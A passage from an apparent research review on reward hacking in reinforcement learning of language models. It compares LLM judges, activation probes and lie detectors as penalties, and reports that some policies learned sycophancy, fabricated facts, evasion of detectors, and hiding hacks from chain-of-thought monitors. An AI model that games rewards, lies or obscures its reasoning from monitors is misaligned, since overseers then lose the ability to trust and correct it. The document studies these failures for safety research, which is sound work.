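### Better designs for medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues tested these lessons in two environments where the hack is harder to define. In the medical environment, the policy answers patients' questions, each followed by a leading question that suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1.0 if Qwen3 235B, the checker here, finds it consistent with a physician's answer. A wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. The hack is sycophancy, which here means endorsing a wrong suggestion.

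Sycophancy earns more reward than honesty here because the questions are hard. Qwen3-4B started with a solve rate of 25% on the standard training set, so when the suggestion is wrong, an honest attempt earns about 0.25 and agreement earns 0.5. With a penalty of 1.0, a judge needs a J above 0.25 to make honest attempts earn more. Both the probe, with a J of 0.08, and the Qwen3 235B judge, with 0.11, were below this threshold. The judge still reduced sycophancy somewhat, but the probe did not.

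The other environment asks for one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward adds scores for correctness (the share of claims that Wikipedia supports), detail (the number of claims, up to 15) and writing quality, and subtracts a small penalty for overly simple prose. Doubling the weight on detail creates the loophole, because the policy can gain more from inventing facts than it loses in correctness. A biography counts as a hack if its correctness is below 0.20 and its detail is above 0.70.

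The improved designs used both a looser threshold and easier training prompts. Those with a language-model judge also switched to a more capable one, and those with a probe switched from a penalty to screening. The table measures hacking relative to policies trained without a judge.

| Environment | Detector | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
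| Medical | Judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biography | Judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

In the medical environment, both improved designs reduced sycophancy to the level of policies trained with the loophole closed. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. Much of the improvement may be due to easier questions. Qwen3-4B solved 56% of the easy set at the start, so an honest attempt already earned more on average than the 0.5 reward for endorsing a wrong suggestion. However, undoing the changes one at a time showed that each helped.

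The biography results depended on the detector. The next table gives average scores on test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Loophole closed | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| No judge | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

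The improved judge eliminated the hack, which required both the looser threshold and the stronger judge. But correctness rose only from 0.23 to 0.32, about a third of the gain that policies made with the loophole closed.

This shortfall doesn't show up in the study's own measure of performance, which in the biography environment is the total score with detail at its normal weight. Policies trained without a judge got the highest reported total, 1.46, because their invented details still counted, while those trained with the improved judge got 1.25.

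The improved probe failed because it was tested on different hacks from the ones that emerged. It caught 68% of hacks in the test data but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking rose sharply. Its looser threshold had raised J only from 0.35 to 0.36. Screening and easier prompts made the results slightly worse here, so neither reliably improves results in every setting.

An earlier abstract by Wong and colleagues for ICML, a machine-learning conference, reported that better designs cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The November 2026 version reports only that some designs returned hacking to its level before training, and concludes that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance.

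### How much the judges depended on known hacks

Wong and colleagues set the judges' thresholds using labelled responses from the same environments, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The hacks among these responses came from three earlier runs in which they let the policy hack freely. They also used such data to set the probe thresholds for the medical and biography environments. A developer who doesn't yet know what the hack looks like wouldn't have labelled examples of it.

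One substitute is to count flags during the first 15 to 20 steps, when hacks are rare and nearly every flag is a false alarm. This would give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate in the programming environment. It would work less well in the medical environment, where the model was already sycophantic before training. It would not give the miss rate in either environment.

Each environment also had one known loophole and a way to label every response. In most real training environments, hacks are probably more varied and harder to label. A judge could then reliably catch one kind of hack while the policy learns another, and without true labels the developer might not notice.

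All the policies were versions of Qwen3-4B. A larger policy might find more sophisticated ways to evade a judge, but it would probably also solve more problems without hacking, which would lower the J that the judge needs. Scale could therefore raise or lower the required accuracy.

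## Penalties based on a model's internal activity

A detector that reads a model's internal activity must meet the same break-even condition as a judge that reads text, because the condition depends only on error rates, rewards and penalties. The two differ in how a policy can raise their miss rates during training.

Some detectors use the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's responses. The policy can affect these detectors only through the text it writes, as with a text judge. Other detectors use the policy's own activity, which training can also change without changing the text. Wong and colleagues applied probes to the policy during training in the programming environment, and its activity shifted away from the pattern the probes detect.

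### Labels from a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied a detector's accuracy while keeping everything else fixed. Their dataset, DolusChat, contains 65,000 simulated conversations. Each gives an assistant some facts and a question, and includes one truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an executive asks about recent problems with an app, and the assistant either reports a fault recorded in its log or denies that anything happened.

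The experiment imitates human labellers who prefer the lie unless something alerts them to it. The detector is a simple classifier that uses the activity in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B as the model finishes processing an answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the dataset and used it to help label the pairs for training the policy. An undetected lie is worth 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. If the detector flags a truthful answer, a careful reviewer clears it, so false alarms do not penalise the policy.

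The policy never receives these values directly. They determine how often a simulated labeller prefers each answer in a pair, and a reward model learns from those choices. Its scores then train the policy with GRPO. An undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected one 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, but its formula gives 12%, as does *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), Cundy and Gleave's own summary.)

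### A break-even rate of one third

If the detector missed lies at random, lying would earn

average reward of a lie = 2 − 3 × detection rate

The truth earns a reward of 1, so honesty earns more reward on average than lying once the detector catches more than a third of lies. The general condition gives the same threshold, because an undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, detection subtracts 3, and J equals the detection rate when there are no false alarms.

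| Lies detected | A lie earns, if misses are random | How often the GRPO policy lied |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.95 | about 85% |
| 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| 60–70% | 0.20 to −0.10 | over 85% |
| Over 80% | less than −0.40 | under 25% |
| 95% | −0.85 | 8% |

Honesty should be the better strategy in every row, but the policies lied almost all the time until the detector caught more than roughly 70% of lies. The rows for 57% and 95% each describe one policy on 100 test questions. GPT-4o labeled which answers were lies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so a rate as low as 8% may partly reflect grading errors.

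### Why a third was not enough

The detector mostly responded to whether an answer was true, but wording also affected its score, so its misses followed a pattern. At the setting used in training, the policies' lies almost never triggered the detector, so those lies earned far more than the average in the table.

The policy trained with a 57% detection rate changed only enough to avoid being flagged. Many of its lies still scored well above truthful answers, just below the threshold for a flag. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also caused more false alarms.

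The switch came at around 70% because the policy had to learn the detector's pattern through the reward model. If the reward model could not distinguish detected lies from undetected ones, it would rank the truth above lies whenever labellers chose the truth more than half the time, which happens once the detector catches more than 38% of lies. If it could distinguish them perfectly, it would rank undetected lies above the truth at any detection rate below 100%. The real reward model fell between these extremes. Its training set of 58,500 pairs included about 17,550 undetected lies at a detection rate of 70%, but only 5,850 at 90%.

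Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation by training a second reward model on the assigned values instead of the labellers' choices, which gave it more information from the same data. With this model, the detection rate needed for policies to become honest was about 15 percentage points higher. The better reward model made policies less honest because it represented the detector's mistakes more accurately.

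They doubt that the reward model explains everything, because as the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the second reward model's ability to recognise undetected lies rose only from 35% to 55%, while lying jumped from about 25% to 90%. However, a modest gain in this reward model's confidence could plausibly cause a sharp jump in lying. Its score is an average weighted by its confidence, so a lie scores higher than the truth once the model gives a probability above two thirds that the detector would miss it. Many lies could pass that threshold at once.

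The 70% figure therefore depends on the amount of data and the quality of the reward model, so it isn't a general cut-off. A larger dataset would contain more undetected lies at the same detection rate, which would probably raise the figure. Model size had no clear effect between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and policies of every size were mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

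The experiment is also relevant to text judges, even though its detector reads the model's internal activity. The reward model reads only text, so the policy could raise its score only by changing what it wrote. In effect, the policy trained against a text judge that had learned which lies the detector missed. A judge used directly in training would reveal each of its misses to the policy without a reward model in between. But the policy would have to find those misses itself, whereas half the answers in DolusChat were lies, which gave the reward model thousands of examples to learn from. It isn't clear which setting needs the more accurate judge.

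The experiment can't show how a judge affects performance, because DolusChat has no measure of task success. An honest answer in DolusChat always earns 1, whereas an honest attempt at a hard programming problem usually fails.

### Exploration and KL regularisation

Cundy and Gleave found that the training method also affected how often policies lied. GRPO samples eight answers to each question, so the policy can produce different lies and training can reinforce the ones that score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on the stored pairs of answers and never samples from the policy. With DPO, policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates and never more than 65%.

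DPO did not produce a sharp switch. A policy that lied as often as labellers preferred lies would lie 24% of the time at a detection rate of 80% and 52% of the time at 35%. The DPO policies stayed much closer to these rates than the GRPO policies, which suggests that they learned the labellers' overall preference but not how to get past the detector. The two methods differ in more than exploration, since DPO also lacks a separate reward model, so exploration may not explain the whole difference. DPO's protection is hard to apply to programming, where the policy is supposed to discover solutions by trying them.

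KL regularisation helped when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 68%, raising the KL weight from 0 to 0.5 cut lying from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. At a detection rate of 91%, the weight made much less difference. Strong regularisation worked here because the reference model rarely lied. Cundy and Gleave question whether developers of the largest models would accept this, since training for reasoning now tends to use very small KL weights.

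### False alarms and random checks

In a cheaper version of the design, no reviewer checks the flags, and a truthful answer that triggers the detector is worth −1. If f is the false-alarm rate, honesty pays when

detection rate > (1 + 2f) / 3

Even with 10% false alarms, that is only 40%. The policies behaved much as before up to a detection rate of about 90%. Above that, false alarms became common and lying increased again. One policy trained at a 95% detection rate lied far more than the others. Cundy and Gleave suggest that false alarms gave the reward model extra information about what triggers the detector, though they call these results preliminary. If they are right, loosening a threshold to catch more lies can make evasion easier to learn.

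They also calculated what reviewers could achieve by checking answers at random, without a detector. At a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, their method needs careful labels for 54,600 of 120,000 answers, including those used to train the detector. Checking that many at random would catch 45.5% of lies, enough to give honesty a higher expected reward than lying, and a policy could not predict which lies reviewers would miss. The detector is more useful when lies are rare. If 10% of answers were lies and the developer used a less accurate detector trained on 300 examples, the method would need 18,000 labels. The same number of random checks would catch only 15% of lies, so lying would have a higher expected reward than honesty. Cundy and Gleave did not train any policies with random checks.

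### Detectors that stayed accurate

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports no evasion when probes were part of the reward. The policy, based on Gemma-3-12B, learned to retract or correct false claims in its own answers. Probes on a frozen copy of the original model scored each attempt, and other checks required the text to be readable and on topic. After 360 training steps, the policy made 10% fewer false claims even without corrections, and its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

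Incentives may explain the contrast with DolusChat, where an undetected lie was worth twice as much as the truth. Here, nothing rewarded a false claim for being false. Prasad and colleagues argue that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the policy than fooling the probes, though they acknowledge that longer training could change this. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and evaluated the results, so the evaluation could have missed any evasion that relied on Gemini's mistakes.

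Their work also suggests that probing a model's internal activity can give more accurate judgments than asking the same model for written grades. When the probes were used to choose the best of 256 attempts at a correction, the choice succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than when Gemma graded the attempts in writing.

*Drop the Act* (2026) reports another frozen probe that stayed accurate, this one trained to detect reasoning that a model writes after it has settled on an answer. On a set of programming problems, the probe ranked responses perfectly throughout training, even as this kind of reasoning became less common. But this behaviour isn't reward hacking, and a policy may have less to gain from hiding it.

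### A signal for taking shortcuts

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) penalised hacks using a signal that needed no labelled examples of hacking. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday tasks, with one sentence in each pair describing a shortcut and the other describing honest work. They then averaged the difference in a model's activity between the two sentences across 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut direction". A rollout's shortcut score measures how far the model's activity during the rollout lies along that direction. In training without a penalty, hacks scored higher than other responses in 97% of comparisons.

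The policies were Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, trained with the same loophole and rewards as in Wong and colleagues' programming environment. Without a penalty, both policies first tried to hack and mostly failed, then made honest attempts for about 15 steps, then returned to hacking with more success. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama still returned to hacking.

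Wu and Tang reduced the reward of every rollout whose shortcut score was above its group's average, either by subtracting an amount or multiplying by a factor. They also tested a penalty from a text judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku. They measured hacking with the loophole open and problem-solving with it closed.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: hacks | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
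| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Text judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Shortcut score, subtracted | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Shortcut score, multiplied | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Loophole closed | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplied version worked best, cutting hacking by Qwen3-4B from 79.0% to 18.1%, but it did not restore either policy to the level reached by training with the loophole closed.

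The two versions used the same signal, so the form of the penalty must explain their different results. Suppose half the attempts in a group are hacks and the signal separates them perfectly, so each hack scores one standard deviation above the mean. At the strength Wu and Tang chose, subtraction lowers a hack's reward from 3.5 to 1.5. An honest attempt with a 15% chance of success receives 0.95 on average, so hacking still brings a higher reward. Multiplication lowers the hack's reward to −1.6. Subtraction also gets weaker as hacks become more common, because each hack then stands out less from its group.

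At this strength, Wu and Tang's formula removes at least the whole reward from any rollout with an above-average score, although they describe the method as discounting. In a group with no hacks, about half the honest rollouts would typically be penalized this way. Yet when the loophole was closed, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the multiplied penalty and 15.2% without it. If the scores were unrelated to whether an honest solution was correct, these false alarms would have acted as random errors, which mainly slow learning.

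At half the strength, 84.0% of Phi-4-mini's responses were still hacks. Wu and Tang chose the strength by comparing hack rates like these, so a developer would still need a way to recognise hacks when tuning the penalty.

The results don't establish that internal signals are better than text judges. The judge did much better than the subtracted shortcut score and somewhat worse than the multiplied one, so the ranking depends on how training uses the signal. Wu and Tang don't report the judge's error rates or the size of its penalty. They first describe the judge as part of training, but later attribute its weaker results to acting only when the model generates responses. The comparison also has no repeated runs or margins of error.

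It is also unclear how long the shortcut signal would stay accurate. The direction barely changed during training, but Wu and Tang checked this only in policies trained without the penalty, where changing the direction would not have raised the reward. The penalised runs lasted 200 steps, and some judge failures in other experiments appeared only after 400 or more.

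## What it costs to punish honest work

False alarms can lower performance even if the policy never hacks. The damage depends on which honest responses the judge flags and how training uses the flags. Phi-4-mini lost almost no performance under a shortcut penalty that probably applied to about half of its honest rollouts, but in other experiments false alarms seem to have prevented much of the learning that would otherwise have occurred.

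### One false alarm in a group of sixteen

On a hard problem, a group of sixteen honest rollouts may contain one correct solution and fifteen failures. Under the programming environment's rewards, the correct solution earns 3.5 and each failure earns 0.5. The table shows the correct solution's advantage after one false alarm.

| Flagged by mistake | Penalty 1.5 | Penalty 3.0 | Penalty 6.0 | Screening |
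|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +3.87 | +3.87 | +3.87 | +3.87 |
| One failed attempt | +3.49 | +2.83 | +1.91 | +3.74 |
| The correct solution | +3.87 | 0 | −3.87 | none |

Penalising a failure spreads the rewards further apart, so rescaling weakens the push towards the correct solution. If the judge instead penalises the correct solution by 1.5, that solution still earns more than the failures, and rescaling restores its full advantage. A penalty of 3.0 on the correct solution makes all sixteen rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing. A penalty of 6.0 teaches the policy to avoid the only solution that worked.

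Like a penalty, screening loses the correct solution if the judge flags it, but it does less harm than a penalty when all sixteen attempts fail. A judge that falsely flags 10% of attempts at random has an 81% chance of flagging at least one of the sixteen. If exactly one is penalized, it gets −3.87 and the other fifteen get +0.26, so the policy learns to imitate fifteen wrong answers. Under screening, the remaining attempts have equal rewards, so they don't change the policy.

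Screening leaves fewer usable rollouts. Random false alarms at a 10% rate shrink a batch of 256 to about 230, a minor loss. Systematic false alarms can do more damage at the same rate because they may remove every correct solution to certain problems. The policy then never learns to solve those problems, no matter how many rollouts it produces.

### Innocent code and abandoned styles

A penalty applies to every token in a response, including the algorithm, the variable names and other code that isn't part of a hack. Random false alarms penalize each feature of honest code in proportion to how often it occurs, so these penalties cancel on average. False alarms that follow a pattern penalize the same features repeatedly, so their effects don't cancel.

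They can also weaken the reward for solving the task. If R is the reward for passing and P is the penalty, a correct solution leads a failed attempt by

R − P × (false-alarm rate on correct solutions − false-alarm rate on failed attempts)

Suppose a judge flags 20% of correct solutions but only 5% of failures, perhaps because complete programs look more suspicious. With R and P both at 3.0, the lead of correct solutions over failures falls from 3.0 to 2.55. Reversing the two rates would raise it to 3.45. If false alarms are random, the rates are equal and the lead stays at 3.0.

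Training may also steer a policy away from a good way of working because it resembles a hack. Suppose one honest style solves 40% of problems and triggers false alarms 30% of the time, while another solves 30% and never triggers any. Without a judge, the better style gets an average reward of 1.7 and the other gets 1.4. With a penalty of 3.0 per alarm, the better style's average falls to 0.8, so training favours the worse one. When the penalty equals the reward for passing, each percentage point of false alarms cancels one percentage point of solve rate. This reversal happens only if false alarms are more common for the better style, because random ones would lower both averages equally.

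Wong and colleagues observed a related problem in one run with a loosely set probe. The policy never took up hacking, so all the flags were false alarms. The probe flagged about 60% of responses at first and almost none by step 400. The false alarms had trained the policy to shift its internal activity away from the pattern that the probe detects. On a separate set of known hacks, the share that the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%.

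### The December 2025 study

Wong, Engels and Nanda first measured the trade-off between hacking and performance in a smaller study in December 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps in an early version of the programming environment, with three random seeds per setting, and tested it on 113 problems. Without a judge, the model found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, it hacked in about 79% of test responses, and in another 14% it solved the problem but still replaced the tests.

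The study compared penalties with screening, using perfect labels, labels randomly corrupted to 90% or 70% accuracy, a probe, and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. With perfect labels, both methods produced models that were better at programming than those trained with the loophole closed. The researchers had not expected this and could not explain it, but it suggested that a somewhat inaccurate judge could still produce models as good as those trained with the loophole closed.

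Runs with more accurate monitors tended to have better final performance. The correlation was 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening, but with about fifteen runs each, that difference is too small to mean much. At the same accuracy, screening reduced performance by 2.3 percentage points less than a penalty did (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). This is the direction expected from the group of sixteen, since screening ignores false alarms when every attempt fails.

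Part of the correlation between monitor accuracy and performance may exist because hacking lowered both. The study measured accuracy during training, and monitors became about 16 points less accurate in runs where the policy learned to hack.

Screening also gave less protection. Hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but in only one penalty run. That penalty run used labels with 90% accuracy, while none of the three at 70% accuracy passed the threshold. With three seeds, chance could easily explain why this happened at the higher accuracy and not the lower one, and the study found no significant link between accuracy and hacking.

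### A judge that was right half the time

The Claude judge caught 85 to 95% of hacks during training but was only about 50% accurate overall. It must therefore have flagged at least half of the responses that did not count as hacks, so its J was at most 0.45. With a J that low, a solve rate of 35% and a penalty of 3.0, hacking should still earn more reward than honest work. Penalizing the responses the judge flagged nevertheless gave some protection against hacking, though it significantly reduced learning. Using the judge to screen responses failed in two of three runs.

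Some of the judge's false alarms were probably useful. On test data, its accuracy was 67% when only successful hacks counted and 84% when attempted hacks counted too. Many of its apparent mistakes were therefore responses that had tampered with the tests but didn't meet the strict definition of a hack.

The remaining false alarms may have slowed hacking without removing its advantage. Suppose there is one hack among fifteen failed honest attempts, and the judge wrongly penalises seven of those attempts. If the judge catches 90% of hacks, the hack's average advantage falls from +3.87 to about +1.0. That is still positive, but a policy that finds the hack late might not adopt it within 200 steps. The same false alarms would cut the average advantage of a lone correct solution to about +1.6, which would explain the lost learning.

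### What the larger study revised

The larger November 2026 study weakened the case for screening. In December, screening with perfect labels had held hacking to 0.9%, but four of ten longer runs ended in hacking. There was a warning sign in the earlier runs, where attempts to replace the tests kept increasing while screening removed the successful hacks.

The December correlation used accuracy during training, so it doesn't contradict the finding that accuracy before training predicts results poorly. It is also little help in choosing a judge in advance, because accuracy during training isn't known yet.

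The December probe, which had learned from examples of the hacks themselves, was 80% accurate during training, yet no policy penalised with it learned to hack. In 2026, a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception failed in most runs. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs. It prevented all hacking when they repeated those runs with the same seeds, and it still suppressed hacking with seven new seeds. But with the new seeds, the policy's internal activity shifted away from the probe's pattern about as much as it had with the probe trained on deception.

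Claims about performance became more modest with each version. The December version reported that the best methods beat training with the loophole closed. An intermediate paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reported comparable performance without a significant increase in hacking, and the 2026 study's conclusions were more cautious still.

### Checkers that reject correct answers

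A checker that rejects a correct answer withholds reward from honest work, much as a judge does when it mistakes honest work for hacking. Rule-based mathematics checkers often make this mistake but rarely accept wrong answers, so researchers can use them to study how much the mistake harms performance with little interference from hacking.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled four answers to each of the more than 250,000 mathematics problems in Big-Math. A rule-based checker rejected about 226,000 of these answers, and two language models agreed that 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. Human reviewers confirmed 199 of a sample of 200. The share of all correct answers that the checker rejected is lower, about 10% if most of the answers it accepted were correct.

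Even that rate can remove much of the learning signal on hard problems. Early in a training run on 5,000 difficult questions, the checker marked all eight rollouts wrong for 50% of prompts. The language models marked all eight wrong for only 35%. By their grading, the other 15% of prompts had at least one correct rollout, but GRPO got no learning signal from it because the checker gave the whole group a failing grade.

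Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck only the rejected answers. The table gives scores for policies trained with and without it.

| Policy and test | Rules alone | Rules and TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four tests | 51.82 | 54.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answers that are hard to check | 58.64 | 68.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of the other three tests | 49.54 | 49.72 |
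| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of four tests | 57.17 | 59.97 |

Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from the test whose answers are hard to check. The other three tests were graded by a rule-based checker, which may have missed some improvement. The training questions were also selected because the checker made mistakes on them, so a typical dataset would probably show a smaller benefit.

Training on harder questions with an imperfect checker worked better than avoiding those questions. When Xu and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with simple, easily checked answers, it averaged only 49.18.

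### What a second opinion gains and risks

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that common rule-based checkers rejected an average of 14% of correct answers. They tended to reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule. On general science questions, one checker rejected 53% of correct answers.

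They also added a small language model to recheck rejections. The policy's best average score over six mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. TinyV added only about 6% to training time, partly because it gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. The gap in scores did not close with further training, so these systematic rejections did more than slow learning. In science, where the checking rules were less reliable, rechecking rejections added 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify.

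A second check applied only to rejected answers can add errors only by rewarding wrong ones. In a test before training, about 30% of the answers that the small model accepted on this second check were wrong. Training still improved, apparently because the policy did not learn to exploit those mistakes.

A more accurate second checker did worse. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model for checking, it recognised 62% of wrongly rejected answers instead of 49%, and it was wrong less often when it overturned a rejection. But after about 450 training steps, the policy learned to exploit it. The training reward jumped while true performance collapsed, and the best score before the collapse was only 55.6. Another specialised checker gave a direct verdict without written reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those GPT-4o would have assigned.

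Some wrong rejections can be fixed without a second model. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers, rewritten in equivalent forms. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused most of the failures. Fixing such errors adds almost no overhead to training and doesn't introduce another judge that the policy could learn to exploit.

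### When a lower threshold catches more and deters less

Developers who worry about missed hacks may lower the score at which a judge flags a response. This helps only while the extra hacks caught outweigh the extra false alarms. The table shows results for a hypothetical judge that scores responses from 0 to 10, assuming a penalty of 3.0 and a solve rate of 35%.

| Lowest score flagged | Hacks caught | Honest responses flagged | J | A hack earns | An honest attempt earns |
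|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 80% | 4% | 0.76 | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 96% | 30% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 98% | 40% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 raises the share of hacks caught by 10 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 6, so J rises. Lowering it further to 3 catches another 6% of hacks but adds 20 percentage points of false alarms, and honest work then earns only slightly more reward than hacking. At 2, the judge catches nearly every hack, but hacking again earns more reward than honest work. A do-nothing program that escapes the judge would also earn more than honest work, at 0.50.

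Wong and colleagues recommend loose thresholds, and loosening did raise J for the probes they tested. They also faced patterned misses, which don't show up in the average J. Suppose the 10% of hacks that escape at a threshold of 5 are all of one kind, which the judge never flags at that setting. Those hacks earn 3.50, or 2.25 more than honest work. At a threshold of 3, the judge catches 60% of them, and their advantage over honest work falls to 1.05. Although J falls, the lower threshold reduces the incentive for the most dangerous hack, but doesn't eliminate it at this penalty.

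### Limiting the damage

A second judge can make a low threshold practical. Suppose the imaginary judge flags everything that scores 3 or more, and a second judge with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate reviews only those flags. If their errors are independent and training penalises only what both flag, the pair catches 86% of hacks and flags 1.5% of honest responses. J rises from 0.66 to about 0.85.

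The second judge would have the same J as the pair if it read every rollout alone. But the pair raises fewer false alarms, and its second judge reads only about 30% of rollouts while hacks are rare. The pair helps less when both judges make the same errors. If the second judge confirms half of the first one's false alarms, J falls to about 0.71. A hack also escapes if it fools either judge, and the policy exploited this weakness in Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker.

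Gupta and Joshi cite a method that reduces that exposure by having a model grade reasoning steps only when every rollout for a prompt has failed. The policy did not learn to exploit the model in that role, although it did when the same kind of model supplied the whole reward.

Smaller penalties protect correct solutions that are flagged, but they require a more accurate judge. With a penalty below 3.0, a flagged correct solution still earns more reward than an ordinary failure. At a solve rate of 35%, cutting the penalty to 2.5 raises the required J from 0.65 to 0.78. Of the four language models that Wong and colleagues tested before training, only Kimi K2.5 would meet that requirement.

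The December study shows why a developer might want a larger penalty. In the penalty run that failed at 90% accuracy, a hack earned 0.8 on average and an unflagged failure earned 0.5, so the policy still did better by hacking the problems it could not solve. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4.0 would lower the hack's average to −0.1. But it would also leave a wrongly flagged correct solution with −0.5, one point less than an unflagged failure.

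## What AI developers report from their own training runs

In the small experiments, researchers left a loophole open on purpose and could label every response. Companies training large models often learn about a loophole only after the model has used it, and they publish far fewer figures. But their reports cover things the small experiments leave out, including large models and hacks that nobody planted.

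### A judge that reads the model's reasoning

A judge can read the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it acts, as well as the result. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) measured how much this helps. GPT-4o judged a stronger OpenAI reasoning model, of the same class as o3-mini, on programming tasks. It caught 95% of hacks of two common kinds when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

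A judge that catches 60% of hacks can't have a J above 0.60, which is below the 0.65 threshold in Wong and colleagues' programming environment. A judge that catches 95% would exceed that threshold if its false-alarm rate stayed below 30%.

Baker and colleagues then added the judge's verdict on the model's reasoning to the reward. With moderate training, the model became more capable and hacked less. With more training, it still hacked at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the hacks.

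The rewards in the programming environment suggest why. If the judge catches 95% of hacks and raises no false alarms, a hack earns 0.65 on average and an honest attempt earns 1.55. If the model stops mentioning its hacks and the catch rate drops to 60%, a hack earns 1.70, more than an honest attempt. The model loses little reward by leaving a hack out of its reasoning, because the checker scores only the code. A judge that reads the code is harder to evade, since the code still has to pass the tests.

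### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

Google unintentionally got a similar result in a small training run that was not part of any production model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common during training, while hack-related wording became 61% less common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

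The 61% is a fall in vocabulary, and the number of openly discussed hacks may not have fallen by the same amount. If the number of hacks rose in line with the associated features, the figures imply the following.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, hacks that the model mentioned in its reasoning fell by only about 10%, and hacks it didn't mention quadrupled. If a judge recognised only the hacks that were mentioned, its miss rate would have risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. With no false alarms, its J would have dropped from 0.89 to 0.64, just below the threshold in the programming environment.

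Google also had a comparison run, which is unusual in such reports. Hack-related wording stayed roughly constant in a similar run after "thought visibility was removed", so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the decline. The quoted phrase implies that the penalty came from a grader that could read the reasoning. That grader could have been a language model or a simple word filter. A more accurate grader might not have prevented the problem, because the model could still avoid some penalties by rewording its reasoning without changing its behavior.

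*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Following such a policy takes some engineering. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's runs had also trained on the chain of thought by accident. Anthropic traced this to several misconfigurations and added technical safeguards, but it doesn't report how the accident changed the models' reasoning.

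### Repairing environments instead of penalising responses

Anthropic mainly describes using automated monitors to find training environments that reward cheating, so that staff can fix or remove them. It began building these monitors during the development of Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it did not detect the model's tendency to reward hack until late in training. The monitors grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

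In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. The model had started writing for a reviewer, even on tasks with no mention of one, and had learned to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training. Going back loses all the useful learning from those days, but unlike a penalty, it doesn't reward the model for hiding the habits.

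By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes to its production environments for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Flagged environments returned to training only after someone had fixed them.

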